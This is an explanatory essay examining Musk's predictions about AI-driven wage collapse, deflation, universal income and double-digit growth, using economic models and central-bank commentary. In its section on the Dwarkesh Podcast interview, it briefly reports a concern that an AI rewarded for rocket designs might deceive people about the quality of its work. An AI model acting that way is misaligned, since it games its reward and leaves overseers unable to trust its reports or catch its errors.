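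Korinek and Suh also modeled an economy with a fixed supply of some resource, such as minerals, land or energy. If that resource accounts for a tenth of the value of output, wages peak after about ten years and then decline, even with business as usual. The economy eventually runs short of what it needs to build more machines, so investment falls behind automation. Musk's exception for power and mass matters because, if those stay scarce, their owners prosper and workers do worse.

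Society could also decide to reserve some jobs for humans. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. With enough of them, wages could keep growing even when machines could do everything. Those two occupations probably couldn't employ a workforce of 170 million Americans, but nurses, teachers and waiters might count too if customers or voters insisted on humans.

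### Why people might keep jobs they couldn't live on

Even if machines become better than people at everything, people could still find paid work because of comparative advantage, a principle that the economist David Ricardo worked out for trade between countries two centuries ago. Whoever gives up less by doing a job has the comparative advantage in it. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs one, because an hour she spends typing is an hour she can't operate.

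The same logic can apply to a robot, though it implies less than it seems to. In an invented example, a robot costs $36,000, works 6,000 hours a year and lasts three years, which comes to $2 an hour. Electricity and repairs add another $1 an hour. In that hour, the robot can clean five hotel rooms or assemble ten chairs, while a person can clean two rooms or assemble one chair.

The robot is better at both jobs, but the person is less far behind at cleaning. She cleans two rooms an hour, which would take the robot 24 minutes and cost $1.20, so a hotel that can get robots at this price will pay her at most $1.20 an hour. A furniture factory would pay her at most 30 cents an hour, because she assembles one chair in that time and the robot needs only six minutes. Comparative advantage makes the hotel job her better option, but the robot's cost limits her pay there to $2,400 for a full year of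 2,000 hours. If robots become half as expensive to run, that limit also falls by half.

She could live on $2,400 only if rent, food and everything else had become extraordinarily cheap. If the law set a minimum wage above $1.20, the hotel wouldn't hire her, and if she kept looking for work she would count as unemployed. If she had a comfortable government payment, she would probably turn the job down and drop out of the labor force. So even complete automation lowers what human work can earn without necessarily causing mass unemployment. The law and people's other income determine whether they end up badly paid, unemployed or at leisure.

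### Work that nobody bothers to automate

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Restrepo is now at Yale and sits on an economic advisory council for the AI company Anthropic. He assumes that AI will be able to do every kind of work, including physical work through machines, with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power will keep growing without limit.

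Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, growing food and advancing science, has to expand or the economy eventually stops growing. Supplementary work, which might include crafts, hospitality and live performance, is pleasant to have, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. In his model, AI eventually does all kinds of bottleneck work, while some supplementary work may remain exclusively human.

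Restrepo argues that this holds despite the gains from trade that Ricardo described. If AI specialized in science and people specialized in farming, both could gain from trade. But the AI side of the economy keeps growing and the number of people doesn't, so there would soon be plenty of science and not enough food, and it would be profitable to use AI on farms too. Once AI does some of the farming, its cost sets the price of farm work for everyone, so a person's wage can be no higher than the cost of the computing power that would replace her.

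Fortune (2026) presented the paper as an argument that most human work isn't important enough to automate. Restrepo does raise that possibility, and much of today's labor market would then survive. But people would keep those jobs because they did them for less than a machine would cost. They might enjoy the work as much as ever, but their wages couldn't grow with the economy.

Labor's share of income therefore falls towards zero in the model, even if pay doesn't fall, because income from computing power grows without limit while wages stay capped. This could take a while, though. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹, the equivalent of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. On those figures, computing power would have to double 16 to 23 times to match eight billion people. The comparison is crude,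 since an AI may need far more or far less computing power than a brain to do the same job, and the estimate for computers dates from 2023.

Restrepo's most optimistic result is that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. He reasons that some of them could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. Competitive markets are supposed to use workers efficiently, so workers shouldn't be able to earn more in that zone than outside it. The result applies to total wages, so an accountant may still lose while a carpenter gains. It also assumes that only labor and computing power are scarce. Restrepo acknowledges that people in an AI-free zone would also need land and energy, and might have to outbid the AI economy for them.

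This result and the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations seem to conflict because they start from different points. Restrepo compares wages under AGI with those in an economy that has no computing power. Korinek and Suh start with workers who already benefit from a large stock of machines and then lose that benefit. In their basic model, too, wages never fall below what people would earn with no machines, but that is far below modern pay.

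In *Discussion* (2025), a response to Restrepo's paper, economists Neil Thompson, Danial Lashkari and Omeed Maghzian praise him for defining AGI in economic terms, which allows a rigorous debate. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, connect his model to an older argument that a superintelligent AI might trade with people much as people might trade with ants, if ants had something useful to offer. The comparison helps explain why work could survive without paying well, since the ants would have jobs but be in no position to bargain.

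Restrepo also describes two ways of getting there. If computing power is the main constraint, AI takes over tasks gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If the constraint is know-how, each breakthrough lets AI take over a task at once, and a worker's pay drops suddenly when she loses her last human-only task. Musk's comments support both possibilities. At Davos he said that electricity was holding AI back and that companies might soon make more chips than they could turn on, which suggests a gradual path. On Moonshots he said that AI could already do half of all desk jobs and that companies hadn't caught up. In that case the losses could come quickly once competition forced companies to adopt AI, which better fits his forecast of a bumpy transition.

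### Where the income would go

If labor's share of income goes to zero, all income goes to the owners of machines, land and other capital. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Musk in February 2026, ask who those owners would be. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to concentrate over the generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

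Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past because capital has depended on labor. A person with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich bought more hammers, each one earned less and workers earned more. The accumulation of capital therefore tended to correct itself, and capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20 and 40 percent. But a robot can use a hammer without a worker. If robots stay useful however many there are, the correction stops and capital's share rises towards 100 percent.

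Ownership is already very unequal. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42 percent owned no stocks in 2022. They suggest that under full automation the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich continued to save more and earn higher returns, the gap would keep growing.

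A family whose main asset is a modest house would do poorly by this reasoning, because the house doesn't help make robots or AI. But the family still wouldn't have to pay rent, which would be worth a lot to people without wages.

The economist Brian Albrecht replied within two weeks in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026), criticizing the essay for failing to separate several questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ultimately pays a tax. For example, a robot that breaks down after a few months may produce a great deal, but its owner has to spend much of the proceeds on a replacement. Capital could then take nearly all income before replacement costs, while its owners have much less left to spend. That would slow the concentration of wealth, but it wouldn't give people without capital an income.

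This makes Musk's retirement advice look backward, because most people come to own capital by saving, and if the models are right, capital will provide income when work doesn't. Schrager (2026), in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, calls herself an AI optimist and says she has bet on AI through her shares in an index fund, but objects that AI can't suspend "the basic laws of economics". If Musk is right about both the robots and the payments, people who saved will have given up a little spending unnecessarily, but if he is right only about the robots, their shares might be their only income.

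### Doubts about speed and politics

University of Pennsylvania economist Ioana Marinescu accepts that labor will eventually be fully automated but doubts it will happen within 20 years. She told Fortune in November 2025 that AI was getting cheaper while robots remained expensive and highly specialized (Rogelberg). People have been improving machines since the industrial revolution, and she thinks progress gets harder the longer a technology has been around. She also thought companies were adopting AI more slowly than many had expected.

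Her point about cost directly affects wages. If the robot in the hotel example cost $200,000 and wore out after a year, it would cost about $34 an hour to run, and the cap on the cleaner's wage would rise from $1.20 to almost $14. Until robots are both capable and cheap, manual workers have a good deal of protection that screen workers lack.

Musk has an answer to the argument about slowing progress. On Moonshots he said that a robot's usefulness is the product of its software, its chips and its dexterity, all of which are improving exponentially, and that robots would eventually build more robots. If each of the three doubled every year, usefulness would grow eightfold annually. But the parts of a robot complement one another much as tasks do in Korinek and Suh's model. Better software and chips add little to a robot that can't hold a screwdriver, and Tesla was still having trouble with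 hands in October 2026.

Samuel Solomon, a labor economist at Temple University, is more concerned about politics. He told Fortune that AI had already created a lot of wealth and would create more, but the key question was whether everyone would benefit. Even if a universal basic income were clearly necessary, he said, finding the political will for it would be a separate problem. In Korinek and Suh's fastest scenario, a legislature would have about three years before wages collapsed.

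Musk doesn't expect much from governments either. He told Diamandis that AI was moving at least ten times faster than they were, and that "the one thing that the government can do is just issue people money." He gave the checks Americans received during the COVID pandemic as an example. Those were a few one-time payments, whereas payments that replaced wages would have to continue every month indefinitely.

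## The deflation forecast of late 2025

Issuing people money, as Musk suggested to Diamandis, helps them only if the money keeps its value. Musk had already predicted that prices would fall, though many people would expect checks for everyone to raise them. On Nikhil Kamath's podcast, released on November 30, 2025, five weeks before the Moonshots episode, he said that AI and robotics "probably would cause significant deflation".

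According to The Singju Post's transcript, Musk said that prices fall when output grows faster than the money supply and rise when it grows more slowly. Kamath asked why prices were still rising if AI made the economy more productive. Musk replied that AI had not yet raised output enough to offset the money the United States was adding through deficits of around $2 trillion. He guessed that output growth would overtake money growth "in about three years", or by late 2028.

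Kamath then suggested that interest rates would go to zero and the national debt would become a smaller problem, and Musk agreed that this was most likely. Pringle (2025), in *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve the ‘insanely high’*, credits the zero-rate prediction to Musk, but it was Kamath's.

Musk had used the same rule in April 2023, when he told the television host Tucker Carlson that there is no inflation as long as the ratio of money to goods and services stays constant, as Fox Business' *Elon Musk* reports. He was explaining post-pandemic inflation, not predicting that AI would lower prices. But he had already said in Dubai in 2017 that almost everything would get very cheap. In the Kamath interview he combined the two ideas and gave a date. He has since repeated the forecast several times. In June 2026 he wrote on X that "we will desperately be fighting deflation," as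 quoted in Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy*.

An earlier warning from Musk about deflation proved wrong. In September 2022, he tweeted that another interest rate increase could send prices down (Fortune, 2022). The central bank kept raising rates, but prices the following March were 5 percent higher than a year before. The investor Cathie Wood made a related mistake in October 2021. *Don't listen to Jack Dorsey on inflation, says crypto bull Cathie Wood* (Mellor, 2021) reports that she expected inflation to fall because of forces such as the cost of training AI, which she said was dropping by 40 to 70 percent a year. Inflation instead climbed to 9.1 percent by June 2022.

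### The money equation

Economists write Musk's rule as an equation:

M × V = P × Y

M is the money supply, V is velocity, P is the price level and Y is real output. In a hypothetical village that has $1,000 and produces only bread, people spend each dollar four times a year, or $4,000 in total. If the bakers make 2,000 loaves a year, a loaf costs $2. If better ovens let them make 4,000 loaves and people still spend $4,000, a loaf costs $1.

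The same equation works for growth rates. If money grows by 5 percent, output grows by 10 percent and velocity is steady, the new price level is 1.05 ÷ 1.10, or about 0.955 times the old one. Prices have fallen by about 4.5 percent. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Money supply | Velocity | Real output | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 5% | Steady | Up 10% | Down 4.5% |
| Up 5% | Down 5% | Up 10% | Down 9.3% |
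| Up 5% | Up 5% | Up 10% | Up 0.2% |
| Up 12.2% | Steady | Up 10% | Up 2% |
| Up 5% | Steady | Up 2.5% | Up 2.4% |

The last row roughly matches conditions in the United States when Musk spoke. M2 was growing by between 4 and 5 percent a year and real output by a little over 2 percent, so output growth would have had to about double to overtake money growth. Musk's $2 trillion deficit figure overstates the problem, because not all government borrowing creates new money. When the Treasury borrows from a pension fund and spends the proceeds, existing money changes hands. The money supply grows when commercial banks or the central bank buy the bonds. M2 rose by only about $1 trillion that year.

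Musk's comparison of money with output is a respectable idea, and its best-known champion is Milton Friedman, who famously said that inflation is always a monetary phenomenon. Mish, an economics blogger, notes that people usually omit the rest of the sentence, in which Friedman blames "a more rapid increase in the quantity of money than in output." *Elon Musk, the accidental monetarist?*, an article from the IEA, a British free-market think tank, calls this "Economics 101". It cites the pandemic, when M2 grew by 26 percent in the year to February 2021 and high inflation followed.

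But the equation is true by definition, because velocity is total spending divided by the money supply. It yields a forecast only with an added assumption about velocity. Musk's rule works only if velocity is steady, and often it isn't. Wood admitted that she had expected inflation to take off when the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, began creating large amounts of money in 2008 and 2009, but velocity fell instead. It also fell by nearly a fifth during the year in which M2 grew by 26 percent, since people stuck at home had less to spend money on, and most of the inflation came later. In 2022, velocity must have risen by something like 7 or 8 percent, because Mish's figures show M2 slightly smaller in early December than a year before, while consumer prices were more than 6 percent higher.

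Nobody knows whether the velocity of money would rise or fall in the future Musk predicts. If people expect prices to fall, they may hold on to their money because they expect it to buy more later. That would lower velocity and make the deflation worse. But Musk also predicts that money will stop mattering. People who believed him would want to spend their savings while money could still buy things, and if millions did so, velocity and prices would jump.

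### What a central bank can do

Musk said that "you simply won't be able to increase the money supply as fast" as output, but he did not say what would prevent it. Most dollars exist only as entries in bank computers, and the 26 percent increase in the money supply in 2020 and 2021 was faster than the 18 percent annual output growth in Korinek and Suh's simulations of AGI. Musk also told Carlson that the federal government "can simply issue more money" and joked about making everyone a trillionaire, to show that issuing money causes inflation. If he was right, issuing more money should also be able to stop deflation.

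The Fed would certainly try, because it aims for inflation of 2 percent. With output up 10 percent and velocity steady, it would hit that target if money grew by 12.2 percent (1.02 × 1.10 = 1.122). The Fed influences the money supply indirectly, by cutting its interest rate so that households and companies borrow and spend more, and commercial banks create new deposits as they lend. It can also buy bonds with newly created money. When it buys them from banks, this first raises the banks' own balances at the Fed. None of that money reaches shoppers unless the banks lend more or the government spends more.

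Interest rates are difficult to cut much below zero, since people can hold cash, which pays no interest but keeps its face value. This becomes a problem when prices fall, because borrowers care about the real interest rate. If prices fall by 4.5 percent a year, a loan at zero interest still costs about 4.7 percent in real terms, because each dollar the borrower repays buys that much more than the dollar she borrowed. If that rate is too high to sustain spending, the central bank has no ordinary way to make borrowing cheaper. Spending then weakens, prices fall faster and the real rate rises again.

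Japan had this trouble for years. After property and share prices collapsed in the early 1990s, companies concentrated on paying off debts instead of investing. The Bank of Japan cut its main rate to about zero in 1999 and started buying bonds on a large scale in 2001, but consumer prices still fell by roughly 4 percent in total between 1998 and 2012. Starting in 2013, it doubled the monetary base, the money that a central bank creates itself, in two years. Much of the new money sat in the banks, and inflation stayed mostly below 2 percent until 2022, when expensive imports and a weak yen pushed it up.

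Japan's experience shows that a central bank can want higher prices and fail to get them for a long time, which helps Musk's case. But Japan's prices fell by only about 0.3 percent a year, far less than "significant deflation", and the cause was weak spending, not a large increase in the supply of goods. The Bank of Japan also mostly exchanged new money for bonds, which did little to make households richer. Ben Bernanke, who later ran the Fed, argued in 2002 that a determined government can always end deflation, if necessary by paying for tax cuts with newly created money. The checks that Musk now favors would work in much the same way, so sending them might prevent the deflation he predicts.

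Zero interest rates would also be surprising during a boom. The neutral rate is the real interest rate at which the economy neither overheats nor slumps. If robots are very profitable, it rises, because companies want to borrow to buy them and people who expect to be richer save less. Two senior Fed officials, Philip Jefferson and Michael Barr, raised this possibility in February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *Federal Reserve officials warn that AI-driven productivity gains could push up neutral* (2026), and Barr did not expect the AI boom to justify lower rates. If the neutral rate reached 8 percent, the Fed would set its own rate at about 3 percent, not zero, even with prices falling by 4.5 percent a year.

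In the speech *AI and monetary policy*, Lane (2026), a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, describes forces that could raise or lower interest rates. Workers who fear for their jobs may save more, which lowers the neutral rate. In one of his scenarios, rates are high while companies build the machines, then drop sharply once capital is plentiful and most income goes to owners who save much of it. Kamath's zero rates are therefore possible, but they fit a slump or the aftermath of an investment boom better than the boom itself.

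### Falling prices in good times and bad

From the 1870s to the mid-1890s, prices fell in the United States and Britain while railways, steel mills and steamships raised output. Mises Wire's *A Tale of Two “Deflationary” Booms* describes record growth in American prosperity during this "Great Deflation". The gold standard tied the money supply to the stock of gold, which grew more slowly than the economy. In Britain the money supply grew by about 1.3 percent a year from 1873 to 1896, more slowly than output. This period is the closest historical match for Musk's forecast, but gold no longer limits how much money a central bank can create.

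The economist George Selgin argued in *Less Than Zero* (1997) that central banks should let prices fall when productivity rises. If a new machine lets a shoe factory make twice as many pairs with the same staff, the factory can halve its price, take in as much money as before and pay the same wages. Its workers gain because their wages buy more. To hold average prices steady, a central bank would have to raise the prices of bread, haircuts and everything else whose cost hasn't changed. In Selgin's view, deflation does harm when it comes from a fall in spending, because the factory then gets less for shoes that still cost as much to make.

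Michael Bordo, John Landon-Lane and Angela Redish tested this distinction in *Good versus Bad Deflation* (2004). They used data from the United States, Britain and Germany before the First World War to separate price declines caused by growing supply from those caused by too little money. They found that both contributed to the deflation of the late nineteenth century, but that the shortage of money did only minor damage to output, and they judged the deflation mostly good. Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe (2004) studied 17 countries over more than a century and found almost no link between deflation and depression outside the 1930s.

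Falling prices hurt American farmers, who owed fixed sums on their mortgages but sold their wheat and cotton for less each year. Their anger about the gold standard dominated the presidential election of 1896.

Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist, thought that preventing this kind of deflation was dangerous. White (1999) explains in *Hayek's Monetary Theory and Policy* that Hayek blamed the Fed and the Bank of England for creating money between 1925 and 1929, when he thought prices should have fallen as American output grew. He considered the crash and the depression that followed an inevitable reaction. Most economists put more blame on what the Fed did after 1929, when it let thousands of banks fail. Hayek's warning would still apply if the Fed responded to cheap robot-made goods by making credit very cheap, since much of that credit might go into shares and property.

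Abundance did not cause the deflation that followed the 1929 crash. By 1933 American consumer prices and output had each fallen by about a quarter, and the money supply by about a third. That year the economist Irving Fisher explained how debt and falling prices can make each other worse, a process he called debt-deflation. Borrowers in trouble sell what they own, which pushes prices down. When they repay their banks, deposits disappear, so the money supply shrinks and prices fall further. The remaining debts become harder to pay because dollars are harder to earn. Companies fail and lay off workers, frightened people hoard cash, and more borrowers have to sell.

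Fisher wrote that "the more the debtors pay, the more they owe." He estimated that by March 1933 Americans had cut their debts by about 20 percent in dollars, but each dollar bought 75 percent more, so their real debt had risen 40 percent (0.80 × 1.75 = 1.40).

In the example where money grows by 5 percent and output by 10 percent, prices fall but total dollar income still rises by 5 percent, so borrowers as a group can pay their debts more easily. Between 1929 and 1933, by contrast, total dollar income fell by almost half. On this evidence, deflation from AI seems fairly harmless.

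But the income may not go to the borrowers. Selgin's shoe workers keep their wages, but an accountant replaced by software loses hers and still has to pay her mortgage. If enough people like her default, banks will sell houses into a falling market, much as Fisher described. Lane also notes that greater inequality can hold back demand, since wealthy people save more of what they earn. Velocity could therefore drop just as output surges, causing both kinds of deflation at once. Government payments would reduce this risk if they arrived before the layoffs.

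Another, more familiar worry is that people who expect lower prices will put off buying. Statement's *Can AI Really Bring Back Cheap Money?* reports that mainstream economists broadly agree this can start a downward spiral of weak sales and lower production. The danger depends on how fast prices fall. People have bought computers for decades knowing that better and cheaper ones were coming, and nobody waits a year to buy groceries. At 4.5 percent a year, waiting 12 months to buy a $40,000 car saves $1,800, which might persuade some drivers to keep their old one. If the price of a robot halved every year, a hotel would have a strong reason to wait, and automation would slow down.

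### Why some prices might not fall

In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen studied why live performances kept getting more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Playing a Beethoven quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did when he wrote it, but musicians' pay has to keep up with what they could earn elsewhere. This effect, now known as Baumol's cost disease, applies to any service in which productivity grows slowly.

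Suppose factory workers and barbers both earn $20 an hour. A factory worker makes ten mugs an hour, so each mug costs $2 in labor, and a barber gives two haircuts an hour at $10 each. New machines then double the factory worker's output to 20 mugs an hour. If factory wages also double, barbers will leave for the factory unless they earn $40 an hour too. A mug still costs $2, but a haircut now costs $20. If wages stay at $20 instead, a mug falls to $1 and a haircut stays at $10. Either way, the price of a haircut rises from five mugs to ten.

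Which of these happens depends largely on how fast money and spending grow. The cost disease changes relative prices, so it doesn't rule out deflation. But it means that while people still do some of the work, much of what families buy will get cheaper slowly or not at all. Full automation would mostly end the cost disease. Haircuts would also become cheap if robots cut hair, or if wages collapsed as they do in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios.

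Robots could build houses cheaply, but they can't add land in the middle of Boston. Housing makes up about a third of the US consumer price index. A family that spends $35 of every $100 on housing would need $67.50 to live as before if everything else fell in price by half and housing costs stayed the same. If everything else fell by 90 percent, it would need $41.50, with 84 percent of that going to housing. Even if everything else were free, it would still need $35. Families that use the money they save to bid for homes in nicer neighborhoods will push up housing costs for others. Poorer tenants, who often spend half their budget on rent, would gain less from the cheap goods.

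Musk's remarks about constraints on power suggest that energy could also stay expensive. Lane cites simulations by economists at the International Monetary Fund in which AI raises US electricity prices by up to 8.6 percent by 2030. Higher power prices raise the cost of nearly everything else, including the robots.

Some goods that AI needs are already getting more expensive. US export prices for goods with a high AI content rose markedly over two years, while other export prices fell or stayed roughly flat, according to *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks.

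### Investment first, abundance later

Aldasoro and colleagues think AI could push inflation up at first and bring it down later, as productivity gains spread. They say the early increase may already be visible, though modest. Demand grows faster than supply at first because a company building a data center needs electricians, copper, chips and power now, while any gain in productivity comes later. Investors also spend more when rising AI shares make them feel richer, and households that expect AI to raise their incomes may start spending the money before they earn it.

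Lane is less sure that people will spend in advance. He argues that most don't know how AI will affect their own pay and will adjust slowly, which would make the initial rise in inflation much smaller.

This disagreement was central to the debate about interest rates in 2026. Thiagarajan, Mocuta and Im, of the investment firm State Street, contrast Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chair in May, with the former Treasury secretary Janet Yellen. Warsh had argued that AI would lower inflation and allow lower rates, while Yellen stressed that AI investment might raise inflation first. Investors made the most enthusiastic forecasts of falling inflation. Euronews (2026) quotes Mike Hunstad, who runs asset management at Northern Trust, as saying AI is "almost like" a monetary policy, one more effective than any central bank's. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, countered that AI was already adding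 to inflation through electricity prices, data centers and the stock market, and that cutting rates in advance would be a mistake.

Jefferson took a similar view at the Fed, saying in the February speech that the rush to build data centers "could raise inflation temporarily" if the Fed did nothing to offset it (GlobeSt, 2026). Jonathan Wright, a former Fed official at Johns Hopkins University, expected little effect either way in the near term. The Next Web (2026) reported that most central bankers at that summer's meeting in Sintra, Portugal, agreed that it would be risky to cut rates in anticipation of a productivity leap. US output per hour had grown by about 2.2 percent in 2025, which looked more like a recovery from a weak period than a transformation.

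By the fall, Warsh had moved closer to the other side. In Bangkok on October 16, he said AI was "hitting the demand side of the economy before it's hitting the supply side", according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026). A month earlier, with inflation well above target and war in the Middle East driving up fuel prices, the Fed had raised interest rates for the first time since 2023. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* that many of Warsh's colleagues blamed data centers for faster price increases and supported raising rates again. In a speech on November 16, Warsh didn't mention inflation but warned that disappointing returns on AI could cause share prices to fall and unemployment to rise. Such a downturn would also lower inflation, by making people poorer.

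None of this refutes Musk, because he told Kamath that the shift was about three years away. The late 1990s offer some support for the idea that productivity growth can eventually restrain inflation. Fair Observer reports that the Fed, after much uncertainty, concluded that information technology had raised productivity growth and that the economy could grow faster without setting off inflation. But prices still rose, though slowly, so even that boom brought no general deflation.

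The size of the productivity gain matters as much as its timing. Aldasoro and colleagues put the median estimate of AI's effect on annual productivity growth at about half a percentage point. If money and velocity grew as they would have anyway, that would lower inflation from 3 percent to about 2.5 percent, which is disinflation. For inflation to fall from 3 percent to below zero, annual output growth would have to rise by more than three percentage points, from around 2 percent to over 5. Machines that could do every job might easily raise growth that much, but the Fed would still have to decide whether to let prices fall.

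## February 2026: growth, debt and jobs in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview

On February 5, 2026, Dwarkesh Patel released a nearly three-hour interview with Musk. John Collison, a cofounder of the payments company Stripe, asked many of the questions and also released the conversation on his own podcast, Cheeky Pint, with a full transcript. Patel said that, by Musk's account, AI and Optimus would bring double-digit growth "within a matter of years". Musk asked whether he meant the economy, then said, "Yes. I think that's right." He also said that the United States would go bankrupt without AI and robots, and that companies with no people would beat companies that had some.

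Unemployment, universal high income and deflation did not come up in the interview. Musk talked at length about machines that replace workers, but nobody asked what the workers would live on, and he didn't raise the subject. He had predicted deflation to Kamath in November and discussed universal high income on Moonshots in January. He proposed federal checks as the remedy for AI unemployment only in April, in the X post that Reason reproduces. Fortune's February 7 report on the interview included the deflation forecast but correctly credited it to Kamath's podcast.

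### Companies without people

Musk said he would be surprised if AI couldn't do everything a person does at a computer by the end of 2026. He called this "digital human emulation" and thought it would give a company access to "trillions of dollars of revenue". His first example was customer service, which he put at about 1 percent of the world economy, or close to a trillion dollars. He argued that AI could take over quickly because it could use the same apps as today's outsourced staff, so clients wouldn't have to rebuild their old software. It would then move on to harder work such as chip design, running thousands of copies of the engineers' programs at once.

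Musk's revenue figure is hard to reconcile with his claims that AI would do the work for "a fraction of the cost" and that all his competitors were pursuing the same plan. If competition drove the price down to a tenth of its current level, a trillion-dollar industry would take in only $100 billion. Call-center workers would lose their wages whether the other $900 billion stayed with the banks and airlines that buy customer service or went to their customers through lower prices.

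Musk expects AI to help human companies only briefly. He warned that his next prediction would sound "kind of doomerish", then said companies made up purely of AI and robots would "vastly outperform" any with people in the loop. He repeated his Moonshots comparison between skyscrapers full of human "computers" and a laptop with a spreadsheet, and said the change would happen "very quickly".

There is a sound argument for this, based mostly on speed. Suppose a project has 100 steps, and AI needs a minute for each while a person needs an hour. A company that has people do five of the steps takes about six and a half hours, five of them on the human steps. A company that uses only AI takes an hour and 40 minutes. Faster AI barely helps the first company, so it has a strong incentive to remove its last few people.

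But those people are often there to catch mistakes. Patel worried that an AI rewarded for designing a rocket engine might learn to convince people that its design was good. Musk answered that "reality is the best verifier", since nobody can fool physics. Patel replied that an AI could still fool people about what it had done. Musk's answer works well for rocket engines, which fail visibly on the test stand, but a bad loan or a flawed pension plan can look fine for ten years. A company that dismissed the people who check its work might therefore outperform its rivals for years before anyone discovered the losses.

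The law would also preserve a small number of jobs, because Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are incorporated, requires company directors to be human.

### More staff at Tesla

Patel asked how much of the human work in a Tesla factory the third version of Optimus could do. Musk guessed 10 to 20 percent, perhaps more, but said, "We would not reduce our headcount." He said Tesla would employ more people, but its output of cars and robots would grow much faster than its staff.

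Tesla could use robots and still employ more people. If robots do 20 percent of the work on each car, Tesla needs 80 workers for every 100 it needed before, so its workforce will grow only if it makes over 25 percent more cars. It could do that by taking customers from other carmakers, but the industry as a whole would need people to buy over 25 percent more cars. Car workers elsewhere can therefore infer very little from Musk's promise about Tesla.

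For much of the interview, Musk presented robots as a solution to a shortage of workers. He said that China has four times as many people as the United States and probably a stronger work ethic, and that American birth rates have been below replacement since about 1971. He wants Optimus to staff ore refineries because few Americans are "pining to refine". In a country that is short of workers, robots can fill vacancies without putting anyone out of work.

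This is consistent with his prediction about companies without people if the two apply to different periods. Tesla could hire for some years while robots do a fifth of the work. But if companies without people win, Tesla will eventually have to let its staff go or lose to a rival that has none. Musk didn't say how long the hiring would last.

### The "infinite money glitch"

Musk's case for rapid growth depends on robots. He said AI alone can at most "move electrons" and make people more productive. He called Optimus "the infinite money glitch" because robots could build more robots. The phrase refers to a kind of video-game bug that lets players collect unlimited currency.

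Collison objected that labor is only one of the things an economy needs. Cheap labor doesn't create more land, and the limit might be copper or some other input. Musk conceded that growth would not be infinite but thought the economy could expand by many orders of magnitude. He estimated that using a millionth of the sun's energy would mean an economy about 100,000 times as big as today's.

That answer is about how big the economy could eventually get, but a copper shortage also affects how fast it can grow now. At 10 percent a year, an economy would take about 120 years to grow 100,000-fold. The years it takes to open a mine might limit growth in the next decade, but the sun's output won't.

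Musk himself gave several examples of such limits. He said that only three companies in the world cast the blades and vanes for gas turbines, and that the turbines are sold out through 2030. A utility takes a year just to study a new connection to the grid. A new chip factory needs about five years to reach high-volume production with few defects. He also repeated his Davos warning about chips without power to run them, and expected the power shortage by late 2026.

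Musk proposes to get around the power shortage by putting data centers in orbit, where the sun always shines. He predicted that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within 36 months, and that in five years a few hundred gigawatts of AI would be launched every year. Patel calculated that even 100 gigawatts would take about 10,000 launches of SpaceX's Starship rocket a year, or more than one an hour. The blogger thezvi answered the 36-month prediction with "No" and cited a prediction market that put its chance at 19 percent.

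### Can a rich economy grow by 10 percent a year?

Musk had given dates for the growth forecast six weeks before the interview, in an X post on December 24, 2025, reproduced by ForkLog. He predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months (late December 2026 to late June 2027) and said triple-digit growth was possible in about five years if "applied intelligence" is a proxy for economic growth.

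In February, Musk used a different proxy, telling Patel and Collison that electricity output was a good stand-in for the real economy and that it was nearly flat everywhere outside China. But the American economy grew for well over a decade while its electricity use barely changed, because rich countries get much of their growth from things that need little extra power. Intelligence could be an equally poor guide to growth, since more architects, however brilliant, don't produce more houses without builders.

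The theoretical case for very fast growth is better than Musk's proxies. As in Trammell and Patel's hammer example, extra machines add less and less while people have to run them. If robots can do the workers' jobs, the economy can build everything it needs to expand, and growth depends mainly on how much it reinvests:

growth = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out

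Suppose $100 worth of robots and other equipment produces $50 of goods a year, a tenth of the equipment wears out annually and the owners reinvest 40 percent of the output. Growth is then 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 10 percent a year. If they reinvest 60 percent, it is 20 percent. But if a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, reinvesting 40 percent isn't enough to replace it, and the economy shrinks by 5 percent a year. So the durability of robots matters as much for growth as their intelligence. Tesla was still working on durability in October 2026.

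In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments and found it plausible that AI able to replace most human labor would make the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. They thought nobody should be confident of this, partly because of regulation and physical bottlenecks. Growth reaches 18 percent in Korinek and Suh's simulations, which rely on the same mechanism.

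Market Realist's *Elon Musk makes a bold prediction for 2026* calls the forecast "quite outlandish" because double-digit growth usually happens in countries that are industrializing, recovering from a recession or fighting a war. The United States last achieved it for a full year during the Second World War, when the government put idle workers and factories to use. China averaged about 10 percent for three decades as farmers moved into factories and companies adopted technology that already existed elsewhere. Both countries had a large reserve of underused labor. Musk argues that robots would provide another such reserve, so these precedents don't refute him, but the robots would have to exist before they could produce that growth.

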